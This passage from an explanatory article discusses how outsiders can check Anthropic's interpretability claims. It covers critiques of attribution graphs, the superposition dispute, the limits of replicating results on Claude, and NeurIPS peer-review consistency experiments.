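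The website of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the critique among its 2026 papers. Joshua Batson, one of the main people behind the attribution graphs, gave the critics feedback on their work. The team and its critics often cooperate, which makes it easier to sort out technical misunderstandings.

### The team's own corrections

Anthropic's researchers had published a similar warning themselves in 2025. They considered a model that computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons:

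|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For an input of −3, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 3. The researchers showed that a transcoder imitating such a model can learn a different mechanism. So they had identified the general problem before the February critique, but the critique added a specific reason to distrust the cross-layer version.

The team has also given up on some of its own ideas, such as SoLU (Softmax Linear Units), which Olah and Jermyn rejected in 2024. SoLU makes strong neuron responses in a layer suppress weak ones. The team had already warned, in the 2022 report introducing SoLU, that it might make some features clearer by hiding others.

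Olah and Jermyn published their assessment of the 2022 report in a Circuits Update, so someone who finds the report through a search engine could easily miss it. Readers who find the misleading "bomb" examples from March 2025 could also miss the team's explanation, which appeared in an update the following month. A journal would normally link a formal correction to the original article. The team could easily add a dated note to the top of each older page.

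After Redwood Research published its own study of toy models, Anthropic's interpretability team added a link and a summary to the comments on its 2022 paper, "Toy Models of Superposition". The team also listed related research that readers had pointed out, but said it didn't understand this research well enough to review it in detail.

### The dispute over superposition

The hardest case is Nick Cammarata's October 2026 argument that he and other researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. His main figures are that 99–100% of last-layer neurons in an improved InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, and that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B had one main function.

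The second figure is less impressive than it may look. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each with a positive and a negative pole. If 90% of the 200 poles are clear, the 20 unclear ones could belong to anywhere from 10 to 20 neurons, leaving 80 to 90 neurons with two clear poles. Even in those, the positive pole might respond to cats and the negative pole to cars, so a researcher using the older definition could still say the neuron has two meanings. A pole with a clear "main" function could also have minor ones.

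Zvi Mowshowitz gave a related warning that the 90% isn't comparable with an earlier count. The InceptionV1 result is stronger evidence because Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same, but a vision network might differ from a language model in this respect.

Many people replicated *Toy Models of Superposition* without noticing a problem because they were checking whether small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which Cammarata's results don't contradict. He disputes whether superposition explains the confusing neurons in real networks, and no replication of a toy model could have settled that. The team wrote in the 2022 report that many neurons respond cleanly to a single feature, and it treated superposition as a hypothesis to explain the exceptions.

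One of the invited comments gave some support to Cammarata's view. Jermyn, Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic found ways to train toy models whose neurons each had one meaning, in at least some cases without making the models perform worse. Cammarata also gave detailed feedback on a draft of the report, according to the acknowledgements, so he was one of its informal reviewers four years before he published his case against its central idea.

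Even if every neuron in a model had a single meaning, there could still be superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers the model passes between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which is mainly about the residual stream, describes one direction for each token in the vocabulary. That is more directions than the stream has dimensions, with only a few strongly active at once. This doesn't prove the model uses all of them as separate features, but Cammarata's count of clean neurons doesn't test whether it does.

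Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. The team would be well placed to write one, because it could count clean neurons in Claude under both Cammarata's definition and its own. Outsiders could run their own test on Qwen3-32B, which is open. They could choose a definition in advance, have people label neurons without knowing which model they came from, and test the labels on new text. If most neurons passed, the team would have a good reason to compare its features with plain neurons in future reports.

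### What outsiders can't check

The superposition dispute is relatively easy to investigate because its main evidence comes from open models. But most of the team's best-known results are about Claude, whose weights and activations outsiders don't have.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| A toy model behaves in a certain way | Everything, by building the same model |
| A method can find features or circuits | Whether it does so in open models |
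| Claude uses a particular mechanism | Claude's answers, and whatever evidence Anthropic publishes |

To test the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, someone could ask an available model for hundreds of couplets and see whether the rhymes are good, but good rhymes don't show when the model chose them. They could also trace the same couplet in Gemma. If Gemma planned ahead too, the claim about Claude would be more believable. If it didn't, Anthropic could reasonably reply that Claude is a larger and more capable model.

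A failed replication on an open model rarely refutes a claim about Claude. A successful one is more useful because it shows that the method's results don't come from a quirk in Anthropic's code. Good examples are Nanda's test on Qwen and Goodfire's test on a task with a known answer. The second kind of test isn't possible on Claude, because nobody knows its mechanisms independently.

Open tools make such tests much easier. Besides the Neuronpedia demo, Anthropic released code for the main methods in the global workspace paper. The team averaged its measurements over 1,000 prompts to build the Jacobian lens, but Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens each seemed to work well. A university group could run that many on a fairly large model.

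If everyone uses the same code, though, they may all repeat the same mistake. The 2022 replications were valuable partly because the researchers started from a written description. It would be useful for at least one group to reimplement each major method from its description and compare the results with those from the released code.

Competitors can check the results more thoroughly than universities can because they have large models of their own. Nanda said he would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini, and predicted that it would be moderately useful. Such an audit would be a demanding test of the lens on a model comparable to Claude, but outsiders couldn't repeat it either, and Google would decide how much to publish.

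The remaining option is for Anthropic to let a few outside researchers run experiments on Claude itself. The researchers could send their experiments to Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic wouldn't have to hand over the weights. Academics already work with open models remotely in this way through NDIF. An outsider who could choose 100 new prompts and see every resulting graph would learn how often the method works without relying on examples the team selected. Anthropic would have to accept some security risk and give up control over what the researchers reported.

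### What would formal review add?

Journal reviewers wouldn't have access to Claude either. They would read the same text as everyone else, and in machine learning they seldom repeat the experiments. Distill's editors had doubts about formal review for other reasons, and experiments have also tested how consistent it is.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions.

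| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted by one committee but rejected by the other, as a share of that committee's acceptances | About 57% | About 51% |

In 2021, each committee accepted about 23 of every 100 papers, and the two disagreed on about 23. Each therefore accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, or about half of its list. The overall rate of disagreement is lower because both committees rejected most papers. If both had chosen 23 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35, so they did much better than chance.

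If NeurIPS rejected one of the team's reports, readers could therefore conclude little from it. They could conclude a little more from an acceptance, since both committees usually agreed about weak papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later concluded that its reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. But they measured a paper's success by its citations, and people can cite a mistaken paper for years.

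Neither experiment measured how well reviewers catch errors. Two committees can disagree about whether a paper is interesting while both think it is correct, or both can accept a paper and miss the same mistake. To measure how well reviewers catch errors, the organisers would have needed papers with known errors, much like the models with planted flaws that Anthropic uses to test its auditors. The experiments also didn't measure how much the reviewers' comments improved the papers, though this may be the most useful part of peer review.

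Formal peer reviewers couldn't have anticipated Cammarata's results, which came four years after the toy models. They might have caught the bias in cross-layer transcoders, but only if one of them had thought of building a small network to test for it. The clearest advantage of formal review is that somebody other than the authors chooses the reviewers and decides whether the authors have answered them.

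The team could get much of that benefit without a journal. For each major report, it could ask an outside researcher to choose the commenters, including at least one who doubts the main claim, and promise to publish whatever the commenters write. Dehaene and Naccache had several weeks and a team willing to run new experiments for them, while a journal reviewer usually has a few hours and a PDF. A sceptic given the same time and help as Dehaene and Naccache would be a better check than either them or a journal reviewer.
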